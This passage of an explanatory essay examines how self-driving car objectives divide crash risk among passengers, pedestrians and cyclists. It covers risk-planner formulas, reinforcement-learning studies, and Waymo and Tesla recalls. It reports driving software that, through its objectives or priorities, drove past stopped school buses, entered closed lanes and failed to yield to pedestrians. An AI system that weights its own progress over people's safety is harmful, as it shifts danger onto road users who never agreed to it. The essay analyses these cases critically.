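A crash penalty affects how much risk a car will take to arrive sooner, but that risk can fall on its passengers, people in other vehicles or cyclists. Software can put too much of the risk on some people because it has no information about them, or because it has the information but gives their safety less weight than other people's.

### People missing from the car's observations

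When designers limit what a car observes to make training easier, they can leave out other people's signals or the people themselves. Gilbert and colleagues compare a car that tracks the eye movements of pedestrians at the kerb to predict who is about to cross with one that keeps a standard distance from everyone, which is cruder but many orders of magnitude easier to train. They also give the example of a planner that models only the road and leaves out pedestrians because including them takes more resources.

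A higher penalty for hitting someone can't make up for missing information. Suppose a car at a four-way stop observes only its distance from other vehicles. On one approach in 100, a pedestrian steps out and the car will hit them unless it waits. The objective subtracts 1 point for waiting and 50 for hitting someone. A car that observed the pedestrian would wait once in 100 approaches and lose 1 point. The car that observes only vehicles gets the same input all 100 times, so it has to treat every approach alike. It loses 100 points if it always waits and 50 if it never does, so it learns never to wait. A penalty above 100 would make it wait every time, including the 99 times when nobody is there.

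No sensor has failed in this example. The cameras may even record the pedestrian, but the policy has no input for one.

Cars on real roads detect pedestrians, so a milder version is more likely, in which the car detects where people are but ignores gaze, gestures and horns. A pedestrian can then no longer catch the driver's eye and wait for a nod. A cyclist who waves the car ahead gets no response, and both may wait or both may go. Since the car reacts only to position, a pedestrian has to step into the road to show that they want to cross, which is the most dangerous way to do so. People who can't step back quickly, such as many wheelchair users, have the most reason to stay on the kerb. These effects follow from the design, but Gilbert and colleagues did not measure them.

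Even a system built to protect pedestrians can fail to take some of them into account. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes the ethics-aware system mentioned above, which penalises hitting a pedestrian or cyclist more than hitting a vehicle. Its policy receives the positions and speeds of up to eight vehicles but of only four pedestrians and cyclists, so if a school class is waiting at a crossing, most of the children are missing from its input.

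When software can't interpret people's behaviour, its developers may want people to behave more predictably. In 2018, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher on the board of the self-driving company Drive.ai, argued that the industry should work with government to "ask people to be lawful and considerate" instead of building AI to cope with rare behaviour, such as someone on a pogo stick. Gilbert and colleagues, who quote Ng, see a precedent in jaywalking. As cars spread, people began to regard pedestrians as a problem for cars to avoid, and pedestrians largely lost control of the streets.

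Ng's call for pedestrians to behave predictably has some merit, because predictable behaviour helps human drivers too and no car can prepare for everything. But it saves designers effort by making people on foot adapt, and small children cannot reliably do so. Following the law would not settle every encounter either, because traffic rules are incomplete and people amend them on the spot, as Gilbert and colleagues note.

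### People the car observes but counts for less

A car can also detect cyclists well and still have an objective that doesn't reward protecting them. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tested this in simulation by retraining three driving systems so that hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcycle was not penalized and did not end the trip. Hitting another vehicle was not penalized either, but it did end the trip. One system prioritized forward progress and largely disregarded both vehicles and people. Another received part of its reward from a written description of its goal, which concerned car accidents. Its caution did not extend to people outside cars, and it hit them more often than the other two systems did. The third system, the paper's own, protected people best, using a model that interprets images and text to judge dangers in context, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the road.

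The test shows that a car which learns to avoid vehicles doesn't automatically learn to avoid cyclists, but it exaggerates the problem because no sensible designer would set the penalty to zero. Under more realistic objectives, which give everyone's safety some weight, the harm comes from many small choices.

### The statistical trolley problem

In the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Many writers have applied it to self-driving cars that must hit either one person or another. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) describes philosophers' disagreement about whether the comparison helps. In real traffic, a car can usually brake, and its software can rarely determine that someone will die whatever the car does.

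The statistical version of the trolley problem concerns ordinary driving. Its best-known proponents are Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. A bull bar is a rigid frame on the front of a car, which can protect the car but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian. Lane position can also shift risk from one road user to another. Over millions of trips, a car that always drives half a metre further from trucks and closer to cyclists changes who dies, even though it never faces a dramatic choice.

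Bonnefon and colleagues start from Germany's ethics code for automated driving, which names safety for all road users as the main purpose and requires, at a minimum, less harm than human drivers cause. These demands can conflict. If a fleet cut passenger deaths from 100 to 40 while cyclist deaths rose from 20 to 30, total harm would fall but cyclists would be less safe.

Suppose a car with one occupant passes a cyclist on a road with a concrete barrier down the middle. The car can keep close to the barrier (position A) or close to the cyclist (position B). Per ten million passes, 4 occupants and 3 cyclists die in position A, and 1 occupant and 5 cyclists die in position B. These numbers are invented. The table shows which position each rule selects, and lower figures are better.

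| Rule | Position A | Position B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total risk | 7 | 6 | B |
| Lowest risk for whoever is worst off | 4 | 5 | A |
| Smallest difference in risk | 1 | 4 | A |
| Occupant's risk only | 4 | 1 | B |
| Total risk, with the cyclist counted twice | 10 | 11 | A |

A car whose objective gives no weight to the cyclist's risk chooses position B, as does a car that weights both people's risks equally, so an observer who saw only that choice could not tell which objective the car had. If the objective weights the cyclist's risk more than one and a half times as much as the occupant's, the car chooses position A.

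Comparing risks one pass at a time can also hide how they accumulate. On a busy road, 40 cars might pass a cyclist in a day, while each car occupant passes only two cyclists. In position A, where the two risks are almost equal for each pass, the occupant's daily risk is 8 in ten million and the cyclist's is 120 in ten million. In position B, the daily figures are 2 and 200.

Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked almost 11,000 people in eight countries how cars should distribute risk. In every country, the vast majority chose not to simply minimise the chance of a crash, and preferences were very similar across cultures. Agreement among participants doesn't make a distribution fair, but it weakens the idea that avoiding crashes is a neutral goal that needs no further debate.

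The car can often slow down and stay behind the cyclist instead. This can lower the risk to both people, but it adds some delay.

### A planner that compares everyone's risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software that makes these comparisons explicitly, using a formula its designers wrote instead of a policy learned from rewards. At each time step, the software generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each one poses to every road user, and follows the best one until the next step.

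The risk of path $u$ to road user $i$ is

$$R_i(u) = \max_t\; p_i(u,t)\,H_i(u,t)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of a collision at time $t$, which the planner calculates from predictions of where everyone will move, and $H_i$ is the harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula takes the highest value along the path because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent.

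Harm depends mainly on how abruptly the crash changes a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, the planner calculates

$$v_{\text{rel}}^2 = v_A^2+v_B^2-2v_Av_B\cos\alpha$$

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B\,v_{\text{rel}}}{m_A+m_B}$$

$$H_A = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v_A-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

where $m$ is mass, $v$ is speed, $\alpha$ is the angle between the two directions of travel and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is how fast the two are moving relative to each other. If a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h runs into a cyclist who is riding ahead of it at 20 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2. The coefficients $c$ come from US crash records, with separate calculations for people inside vehicles and people outside them. They also take account of which part of the vehicle is hit. The model deliberately leaves out age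 and gender.

The planner then adds up the risks in a cost function:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

| Term | What it measures | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $J_B$ | Average risk of all road users | Lowers the total |
| $J_E$ | Average difference in risk between pairs of road users | Evens out risk |
| $J_M$ | Greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely | Avoids the worst injuries |
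| $J_R$ | Risk to people who are responsible for the danger | Gives those people less weight in the average |

The weights $w$ set the importance of each term. A fifth principle is a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it, for example, the car has to stay behind. The planner may choose a path above the maximum only if every other path is also above it, and it then ignores speed and comfort.

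In the lane example, the average risk is 3.5 in position A and 3 in position B, and the difference is 1 in A and 4 in B. The greatest possible harm is death in both, so $J_M$ doesn't affect the choice. With equal weights and nobody at fault, the total is 4.5 for A and 7 for B, plus the same $J_M$ term for each, so the planner picks A. It would pick B only if the average had more than six times the weight of the difference.

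Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, object that some of the principles have been taken out of context and can directly oppose each other. They do so in the lane example, where the average favours B and the difference favours A. Adding the terms together settles the conflict only because someone has chosen the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights as an illustration and want road users to agree on the real ones. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a later book on such dilemmas by Paulo and Kirchmair, who also argue that the public has to decide.

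Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some written to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Because most risks were close to zero, they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one, but exposed other people to much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks because a crash harms them more.

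The crashes that occurred in the simulation gave weaker support, since total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes. A planner that relies on inaccurate estimates can divide the estimated risk fairly and still divide the actual risk unfairly. The simulated road users also followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility principle.

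### What other road users can see

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that a fair planner must also account for how well other road users can predict the car. An automated car overtaking in a driver's blind spot can detect the driver, but the driver doesn't know the car is there. The paper criticises Geisslinger's planner for ignoring such asymmetries. That planner does calculate harm separately for each side of a crash, so the criticism applies mainly to differences in what each side can predict.

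One planner can minimise the risk to its own car, the risk to everyone else or the average of the two. In 683 scenarios with junctions, merges and motorway traffic, minimising the average raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with protecting only the car, and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only the risk to everyone else worked worst overall, because it put the car itself in significant danger.

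Protecting other road users as well reduced the car's progress only slightly. In the junction scenarios it travelled 51.7 to 52.0 metres on average, compared with 52.3 when it protected only itself. It also merged into narrower gaps when others could predict its movements well. However, the risks are estimates, and the results don't include separate figures for pedestrians and cyclists. The other road users did not react to the car here either.

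### Teaching a policy to count risk to others

Li and Okhrin applied Geisslinger's principles to reinforcement learning. Training maximizes the usual driving reward while keeping a separate risk score below a limit. In ethical mode, the score combines the average risk, the differences in risk among road users and the greatest harm. In selfish mode, it includes only the risk to the car itself. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so training replays them more often.

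The researchers trained it on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes and tested it on 75 others. The table gives average risk scores under the strictest limit, along with those of a standard car that used a simpler learning method and no risk score.

| Mode | Risk to the car itself | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The ethical car did better on both counts, but most of the improvement came from including any measure of risk in the objective. Adding either risk score as an ordinary penalty to the simpler learning method cut the risk to others from 0.398 to about 0.16. The difference between the ethical and selfish modes was also small compared with the variation in the results. The fairer objective helped only when the system could learn it properly. In two versions of the system with a component removed, the ethical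 mode put others at more risk than the selfish mode in five of six comparisons.

A selfish car protects others to some extent because a crash usually hurts both sides. This protection should be weakest for cyclists, because hitting one barely changes the car's speed. The averages could hide this gap, since Li and Okhrin don't break them down by type of road user. In one scene they describe, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard car and the two versions with a component removed squeezed past the cyclist, while the full ethical system stayed behind.

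The scenes came from real traffic, but the policy had advantages it would lack on the road. It received accurate positions and speeds, and the risk calculation during training used the paths that pedestrians and cyclists actually took, with some random error added. A car on the street would have to predict those paths, and any prediction errors would mostly endanger the people the score is meant to protect.

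### What counts as a fair division

According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), UN and EU rules for approving automated vehicles rely on the absence of unreasonable risk. Positions A and B could both pass that test, so choosing between them requires another principle.

Minimising total harm saves the most lives and counts everyone equally, but it can leave one person with most of the risk, as position B does. Its defenders can reply that people cycle on some days and ride in cars on others, so everyone gains in the long run. But someone who cycles everywhere and never rides in a robotaxi bears the extra risk without the benefit. The total also depends on how many people are in the car. With three occupants, the total risk is 15 in position A and 8 in position B, so the cyclist's risk would need far more weight for position A to have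 the lower total.

Equalising risk avoids this concentration, but it can favour an option that is worse for everyone. A position C with a risk of 6 for both the occupant and the cyclist would be equal, but worse for both than A or B. Geisslinger's planner reduces the problem by adding the average risk to the difference, and with equal weights it ranks A above C. But if A were unavailable, it would choose C, with a total of 6, over B, with a total of 7. Designers could prevent this by first discarding any option that is worse for everyone than another available option.

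Others would give priority to people without protection. An EU expert group wants vulnerable road users to have a similar level of protection to everyone else, and counting each person's risk equally didn't achieve this in Geisslinger's simulations. Giving extra weight to a cyclist's risk expresses a judgement that people who already carry more risk should not have to take on more. Some object that this counts the cyclist's vulnerability twice, because the harm formula already accounts for it, but the formula only estimates how badly the cyclist would be hurt. A more practical worry is that a car that measured vulnerability in detail might pass closer to cyclists who wear helmets, penalising them for being careful. Setting the weight by type of road user avoids this.

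Responsibility offers another reason to protect cyclists, who bring far less mass and speed to the road than drivers do. Geisslinger and colleagues would therefore give all motor vehicles a small share of responsibility. But they would also give less weight to the risk to people who break traffic rules, partly to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars that they know will stop. They acknowledge that software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life. As a safeguard, they say responsibility can never cancel out a person's risk entirely. This works only if the discount is divided by the number of road users, as the average risk is, but the printed formula omits that step. Without it, in a scene with two people, the planner could gain from endangering anyone it rated more than half responsible.

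The rule could also make the effect of missing information worse. A pedestrian may step into the road because the car responds to no other signal. The planner may then treat that step as a violation and give less weight to the pedestrian's safety.

Passengers have a claim to protection because they have entrusted their safety to the car and cannot take over. A commercial argument for protecting them is that people may refuse to buy cars that would sacrifice them, and any lives those cars would have saved would then be lost. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online studies in which participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted others to buy them, but preferred cars that protect passengers at all costs for themselves.

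However, a cyclist never agreed to the arrangement, and the passenger benefits from the trip. The survey also concerned unavoidable crashes, where protecting a pedestrian meant sacrificing the passenger. The conflict may be much smaller in everyday driving. In Tolksdorf and colleagues' simulations, passengers' risk rose by less than a tenth. In Li and Okhrin's simulations, passengers' risk under the strictest limit was slightly lower in ethical mode than in selfish mode.

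## Learned driving on public roads: caution, assertiveness and delay to others

The weights behind most of the simulated cars described so far are public or can be requested from the researchers, but companies that run self-driving cars on public roads keep theirs private. These companies have published parts of their training methods, and their recall filings sometimes record which goal the software prioritized. Most of this evidence concerns Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that carries passengers without a driver in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Some concerns Tesla, whose customers must supervise the software as it drives.

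### Objectives that nobody wrote down

Companies often start by training a model to predict what recorded human drivers did next, so its objective is similarity to human driving. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale of Waymo trained a model on 30 million examples of human driving and found that copying alone was not enough. They added artificial mistakes to the data so the model could learn to recover from them. They also added penalties for bad outcomes such as collisions, and a term that encouraged progress.

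A model trained to imitate human drivers learns their habits as well as their skills. Suppose human drivers stop for a pedestrian waiting at a marked crossing in 30 cases out of 100, and nothing in the model's input distinguishes those cases from the rest. A model that reproduces the full range of human behaviour will stop about 30 times, but one that always takes the most likely action will never stop, because driving on is more likely each time. Nobody chose that result, and the model would still match the human drivers in 70% of cases. A penalty for crashes would barely change this behaviour, since pedestrians who see that a car isn't stopping usually stay on the kerb.

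Companies can train a driving policy by imitation and then improve it with reinforcement learning in simulation. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), by Yiren Lu and colleagues at Waymo and elsewhere, describes a policy trained on more than 100,000 miles of city driving and then improved with a reward that penalised only collisions and leaving the road. In the most difficult scenarios, it had over 38% fewer safety failures than a policy trained by imitation alone. Because the reward covered so little, the rest of the car's behaviour, including whether it goes first at a crossing, comes mainly from the people it copied. Leaving out human data doesn't solve the problem either, since the self-play cars that Sisask and colleagues trained without it often drove past waiting pedestrians.

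Interventions by safety drivers are another source of feedback. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Alex Kendall and colleagues at the British company Wayve trained a real car to follow a lane by rewarding it for the distance it covered before the safety driver took over. The safety driver's judgement was therefore part of the objective. Safety drivers on a quiet road mostly take over when the car is about to leave its lane, but in a city they also take over when it hesitates and someone behind honks. If engineers count those takeovers as failures, training will make the car less hesitant, even where hesitating protects a pedestrian.

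Passenger ratings would be lopsided in a similar way, because a passenger can complain that the car waited too long at a crossing, but a pedestrian whom the car ignored cannot rate the ride. Passengers do object to hard braking and to close calls that they notice, so their ratings would reward some kinds of caution. Companies publish little about whether these ratings affect training. In a December 2025 account of its methods, Waymo described a "critic" model used to find poor driving and help produce better training examples, but did not publish the critic's scoring formula.

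### The costs of waiting and of pushing ahead

A car that stops whenever it is unsure can delay other drivers far more than itself. Suppose a robotaxi blocks a lane for two minutes while ten cars a minute arrive behind it. By the time it moves, 20 cars are waiting. If 30 cars a minute can then get through, the queue takes another minute to clear. The drivers behind lose 30 minutes in total, while the robotaxi loses two. An objective that counts only the robotaxi's travel time leaves out most of this delay and gives no extra weight to an ambulance in the queue.

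An extreme case of this occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power outage switched off traffic lights and Waymo cars stopped at junctions across the city. Waymo explained that its software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The outage caused a spike in requests, and the replies took too long. Waymo's account therefore attributes the problem to a rule about requesting help and too little capacity to answer. Waymo also said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and that it planned to give them information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

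Driverless cars that block emergency crews are a more serious problem. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation of hundreds of incidents, based on sources including government records, police reports, lawsuits and videos. City leaders in Austin, Texas, said that Waymo cars had obstructed emergency operations, including the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. San Francisco officials said police officers frequently had to deal with stalled robotaxis. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. California has since authorised emergency officials to order driverless cars out of an area (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*).

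Pressure to avoid such delays favours more assertive driving. In late 2025, a Waymo product director told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had been making its cars "confidently assertive", which it considered necessary to expand in busy San Francisco. Some assertiveness can also help other road users, because a car that never edges forward at a crowded four-way stop may never get a turn, and the drivers behind it may swerve around it. But more assertive driving can cause harm at a crossing, where the person giving way is a pedestrian.

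Waymo cars were failing to yield at some crossings before that interview. In December 2024, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler filmed them repeatedly driving past while he waited at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. CNN's investigation also found complaints of close calls with cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. The cause of these incidents has not been disclosed. A car that detects a waiting pedestrian and drives on may be copying human habits, but it may also give yielding a low weight or wrongly predict that the person will stay put.

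In February 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles because its driver-assistance software could roll through all-way stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). This is Tesla's best-known example of bending the rules, and it was deliberate. According to the recall filing, the car did so only when the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and the speed limits were low, so the cause on record is a rule that engineers wrote. Tesla removed the feature with a software update.

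Many people roll through empty junctions, where a full stop only adds delay, so there is a case for such a rule. But it relied on the software to detect everyone nearby. A full stop gives a car more time to correct a missed detection, and a pedestrian more time to react. The rolling stop removed that extra time in exactly the cases where the software had failed to detect someone.

Tesla also lets drivers choose how assertively the car drives. In October 2025, it introduced a profile called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the existing "Hurry" profile. Users of the self-play policy from Cusumano-Towner and colleagues could similarly change its weights after training. On a public road, though, the person who picks the profile saves time, while people in other cars and on the pavement bear part of the added risk without a say in the choice. The same month, federal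 investigators began examining about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the software had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes. Those reports alone are not enough to tell whether the cars misread the road or put too much weight on progress.

### Why Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses

Most US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, media reports prompted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls, to open the investigation described in its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

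Waymo gave its explanation that December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its software to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. That goal had caused no known problem of this kind until 20 August 2025, when Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the update, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopping for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the path.

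An invented calculation shows how this can happen without any change to the objective. Suppose the software assigns a penalty of 10 to blocking a bus and a penalty of 4 to passing one with its stop arm out. If it estimates a 10% chance that it is blocking the bus, waiting has an expected penalty of 1, so the car waits. If an update raises the estimate to 60%, the expected penalty for waiting rises to 6 and the car drives past. The penalties were wrong from the start, but they did no harm while the estimates stayed low. Only a penalty above 10 for passing would make the car wait whatever the estimate.

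This is the clearest case on record of an objective causing dangerous driving by a commercial robotaxi. Waymo's remedy changed the order of priorities so that moving out of the way no longer took precedence over staying stopped for the bus. It is unclear from the filing whether those priorities came from a learned reward, a hand-written rule or a mixture, so RL may not have been responsible.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo traced the first known incident to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph, then passed a school bus before it had retracted its stop arm. Engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing an increase in such events, and Waymo updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Its safety board also considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the filing gives no figures for human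 drivers or Waymo's cars. Authorities in Texas had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined because it believed the fixes were sufficient.

In January 2026, Waymo cars in Austin were involved in two more incidents, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, is examining. One involved a bus on a special-needs route, and the NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it described the investigation. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the 2025 fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026).

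That count shows that correcting one order of priorities did not end the problem. The later incidents may have come from another conflict between goals, a failure to detect the bus's signals or a remote worker's mistake. The count doesn't show that the update made the cars worse, because the behaviour in Waymo's filing lasted only about eight weeks before the fix was complete, while the investigation continued for almost a year afterwards, with schools and police watching closely. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is hidden and that Waymo reports no citations since March. Citations count only the violations that the police acted on.

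### Closed freeway lanes

Six Waymo cars in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into planned freeway work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed freeway lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles.

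In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the defect to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", a failure to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first could lead a car into a closed lane even if it detected every cone. For example, if a truck drifts towards the car and the software gives too little weight to the danger of a work zone, it may choose the closed lane as the safer option. This would be a fault in the objective, whereas missing the cones would be a fault in perception. The filing does not identify which of these faults affected each of the seven Bay Area cars. It records that the six Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs.

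The remedy addressed both explanations. Waymo improved the recognition of work zones, gave them a higher priority relative to other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It also improved advance information about planned closures and expanded the help remote staff could give. The first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, did not mention a change in priorities as part of the remedy, and the public learned of it only from the amended version in July. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

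Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. A few days later, three cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

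California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had also become concerned and cited two incidents, which Potter dates in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police slow all the lanes by driving in front of the traffic. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

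On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". To return, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026).

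Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in all the areas where it offered them, which also included Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued its service on surface streets and kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo said the incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One describes cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This wording suggests a perception problem more strongly than the June recall's did, though failing to avoid a closed lane could also involve a bad choice. In late November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

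The other recall concerns junctions where a person directs the traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and then failed to stay stopped. A cautious driver who loses sight of an officer keeps waiting, so the software must have had some rule or learned tendency to proceed when the officer's signal disappeared, in addition to the perception problem that the obstruction suggests. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

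### When the car detects a danger and keeps going

Waymo's flood recall shows that a car can detect a hazard and still make an unsafe decision. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads.

The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), gives no reason for this. The objective may have put too much weight on progress, or on the risk of being hit from behind after stopping on a fast road, or the car may have misjudged the depth of the water. The interim remedy does not help distinguish these explanations, because Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from roads at risk of flooding instead of changing how the cars responded to water.

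A danger is harder to handle when no sensor can detect it yet. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA noted that it happened during drop-off hours, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

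Even if that estimate is right, it covers only what happened after the child came into view. By then, the driving system had already set the car's speed for passing a row of parked vehicles beside a school. Driving at 10 mph would have reduced the danger to hidden children but delayed everyone behind. The system's objective has to weigh that danger against the delay before anyone appears, and a car can react perfectly and still have approached too fast. The official cause has not been determined.

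### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's overall crash record is much better than these incidents might suggest. According to Potter, the company was claiming by November 2026 that its cars had 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries. These figures do not separate people inside the cars from people outside them, so they do not show how well the cars protect people outside.

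Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published separate figures in 2025, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to the end of January that year. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA. For the human crash rate, they used police-reported crashes of similar vehicles on similar roads in the same cities, and adjusted injury crashes upwards to account for unreported ones. The Waymo cars had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists.

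In a separate study, Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims. They found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. Using liability claims avoids some problems with police reports and focuses the comparison on crashes for which the insured driver may be responsible. Waymo helped produce both studies and supplied the mileage, but outsiders can check its reported crashes in the federal data.

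The 92% reduction in pedestrian injuries is evidence against the idea that Waymo protects its passengers by endangering people on foot. The results are less informative about Waymo's late-2025 push for assertiveness, because the separate figures end before it began. They also cover only surface streets, so they provide no evidence about freeway work zones.

Crash rates also miss harms that do not end in a crash. If a car never yields at a crossing, pedestrians may learn to wait until it has gone. They are then delayed more even though their injury rate stays low, much as happened at the Manchester junction. The school-bus fault, the best-documented failure of an objective, would not have appeared in the crash figures either, because Waymo knew of no collisions from it. Measuring these failures would require counting how often the cars met a stopped bus or a waiting pedestrian and how often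 they stopped.

Total mileage is a poor substitute for the number of encounters, because most of Waymo's miles included no stopped school bus and no freeway construction. A dozen citations or 11 closed-lane entries look rare against the 61.5 million miles that a California State Assembly document says Waymo has driven since 2023. But a car that met 1,000 stopped buses and passed 12 of them would be failing about once in 83 encounters, however far it had driven.

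### Why outsiders can rarely identify the cause

| Event | Cause on record | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla rolling stops, recalled 2022 | A feature allowed them | Rule |
| Waymo cars not yielding at crosswalks | None given | Undisclosed |
| Tesla red-light and wrong-way reports, 2025 | None established when the investigation opened | Undisclosed |
| School buses, September to November 2025 | Clearing the way outranked staying stopped after a change in prediction | Objective, triggered by prediction |
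| School buses after the fix | Under investigation | Undisclosed |
| San Francisco outage, December 2025 | Too many requests for human confirmation | Rule and staffing |
| Child struck in Santa Monica, January 2026 | Under investigation | Undisclosed |
| Emergency crews blocked in Austin, March 2026 | None given | Undisclosed |
| Phoenix work zones, April 2026 | Cars did not recognise closure signs | Perception |
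| Flooded road, April 2026 | Car detected water but did not stop | Undisclosed |
| Bay Area work zones, May 2026 | Wrong priority, missed work zone or both | Objective, perception or both |
| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Cars failed to recognise and avoid them | Perception, at least partly |
| Police traffic break, November 2026 | None given | Undisclosed |
| Officer directing traffic, recalled November 2026 | Something obstructed the officer | Probably perception |

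Most of the explanations in the table come from the company that built the car. NHTSA's recall form has a field for the cause of a defect, but Waymo left it blank in the school-bus, flood and June work-zone filings. Information about the car's priorities comes from other fields, such as the description of the defect or the remedy. Words like "prioritizing" also don't specify how much weight each objective gets, so nobody outside the company can calculate when the car would make the same choice again.

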